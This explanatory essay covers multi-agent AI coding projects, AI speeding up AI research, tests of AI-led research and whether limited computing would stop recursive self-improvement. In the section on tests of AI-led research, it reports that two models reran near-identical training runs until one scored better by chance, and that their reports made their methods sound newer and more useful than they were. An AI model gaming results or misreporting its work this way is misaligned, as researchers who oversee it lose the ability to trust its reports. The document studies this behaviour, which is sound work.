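In two larger projects in early 2026, many agents shared one job. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes one of them, in which Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions for a processor. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

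At first the work was easy to divide because hundreds of tests were failing for separate reasons. Each agent claimed a different test by writing a file that served as a lock. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was one giant task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 15 of them added nothing.

Carlini solved the problem with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the agents' compiler had mishandled something in the selected files. Different agents got different selections and found different bugs, so they could work in parallel again. The finished compiler can build a version of Linux for three types of processor, but it relies on GCC for one step on ordinary PCs and produces slow code.

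The remedy worked because a correct compiler already existed for comparison. Researchers looking for a new result have no known answer to compare against, so they may find it harder to break a problem into pieces that agents can check separately.

Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the first agents at the coding company Cursor chose their own tasks from a shared file. An agent had to lock the file to change it, and some held the lock too long or failed to release it. Twenty agents produced as much as two or three, an efficiency of 10 to 15 percent. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change if the file had changed since the agent read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

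Giving agents different roles helped more. Planners divided the project into tasks, and each worker completed one task without contacting the others. Hundreds of agents then worked for about a week on a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive said the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

The follow-up, Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes three more bottlenecks:

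- One agent checked and combined everyone's changes, so hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Cursor removed the role.
- Every change had to leave the whole program free of errors. A single typing mistake could stop all progress while many agents tried to fix it. Cursor began to accept a small, steady number of errors and suggested that an agent could clean them up before release.
- Hundreds of agents compiled the same large program at once and overloaded the disk. After agents split the program into separate parts, the system ran several times as fast.

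At its peak, the system made about 1,000 code changes per hour. Both projects show that redesign can remove much of the waiting, as it did for Quicksort and Linux. Neither project measured a speedup for the finished product, because nobody gave the same job to one agent or a few agents and compared the time and quality.

### More code and faster research

Anthropic's 2026 figures allow a rough comparison between code and research. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's programs, and that engineers were producing roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes AI as already speeding up the company's work.

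In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI (quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

Amdahl's law can reconcile the two figures. If coding originally took up less than 57 percent of the time, making it eight times as fast and changing nothing else would make research less than twice as fast. But the extra code may be less useful, so the true gain in coding may be less than eightfold. We can't tell from the two figures how much each explanation contributes.

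AI is also improving at choosing the next experiment, another important part of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude scored 51 percent in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. If this judgment takes up much of the time not spent coding, further progress would raise the limit on how much the whole project can speed up.

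### Tests of AI-led research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project. They gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new way of improving a language model. For comparison, they used a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper describing that method.

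Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Because its method made training slower, the gain was 15 percent over the same training time. Sol also seemed to have adapted older methods instead of inventing a new one. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reports made the methods sound newer and more useful than they were.

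Such reports create more work for people. If a researcher has to check every result by hand, a hundred AI workers produce a hundred reports for that one person to read. Owen and Bye also tested newer models whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding that method, but none of these models fully matched it, so carrying out an idea was difficult as well as finding one.

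A second test used research questions from two unpublished papers. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for AI use and additional GPU time. The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote papers without help. The original authors graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

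The two agents had trouble deciding which ideas deserved more work and when to give one up. Neither spent half of its $3,000 budget, and one stopped seven hours early, so a larger budget would probably not have made these papers succeed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts this with the progress agents now make on tests where success is easy to verify.

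Three research questions are too few to estimate how often AI would succeed, and the models keep changing. Newer models still have gaps in related work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

### Would limited computing stop an acceleration?

If AI systems learn to do this research well, they could improve AI by finding better algorithms, and the improved AI could find the next ones sooner, all without new chips. People disagree about whether this acceleration would last, because a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments.

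Economists have a standard formula for work that needs two inputs. Suppose thinking and experiments are equally important at first, the computing for experiments stays fixed, and the amount of thinking rises by a factor of L. Then

speed of research = (½ + ½ × L^−r)^(−1/r)

Here r measures how hard it is to make up for missing experiments with more thinking. When r is 1, the formula is Amdahl's law with a sequential fraction of one half. As r approaches zero, the formula approaches the square root of L, which grows without limit.

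| r | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

There are good reasons to expect a low limit on how much adding AI workers can speed up research. Some improvements show up only in large models, so testing them takes a lot of computing. AI workers also use chips. OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, in a passage quoted by Zvi in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*. If the total number of chips is fixed, running more AI workers leaves fewer for experiments. According to The Decoder, computing is the only limit on the pace of progress in Anthropic's scenario for full self-improvement.

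Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in 2025 that limited computing power would probably not stop research from accelerating at first, though it might later. Estimates of r come mostly from other industries and from modest changes in labour, so they may be a poor guide to the effect of a huge increase in the number of researchers. Capable AI researchers could also design smaller experiments and stop failing ones early. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments.

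That last point holds only if experiments stay the same size. If training becomes ten times more efficient but researchers need to test models that take ten times as much computing, they can run no more experiments than before.

Neither side can rely on the 2026 tests of AI-led research, because poor judgment stopped the agents before a shortage of computing power could. An AI company could get better evidence by randomly assigning similar projects to three groups. One would have the usual resources, another 100 times as much AI labour, and the third ten times as much computing power for experiments. People would then measure how much each group's methods reduced the computing power needed to reach a given score on unseen tasks.

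The increase in AI labour has to be large for the predictions to differ clearly. With ten times as much, the formula predicts speedups between 1.8 and 3.2, and ordinary differences between projects could hide a gap that small. With 100 times as much, the range is 2 to 10. Because r may change as AI labour grows, companies would also need to publish several years of records on their researchers, AI use, experimental computing and progress.
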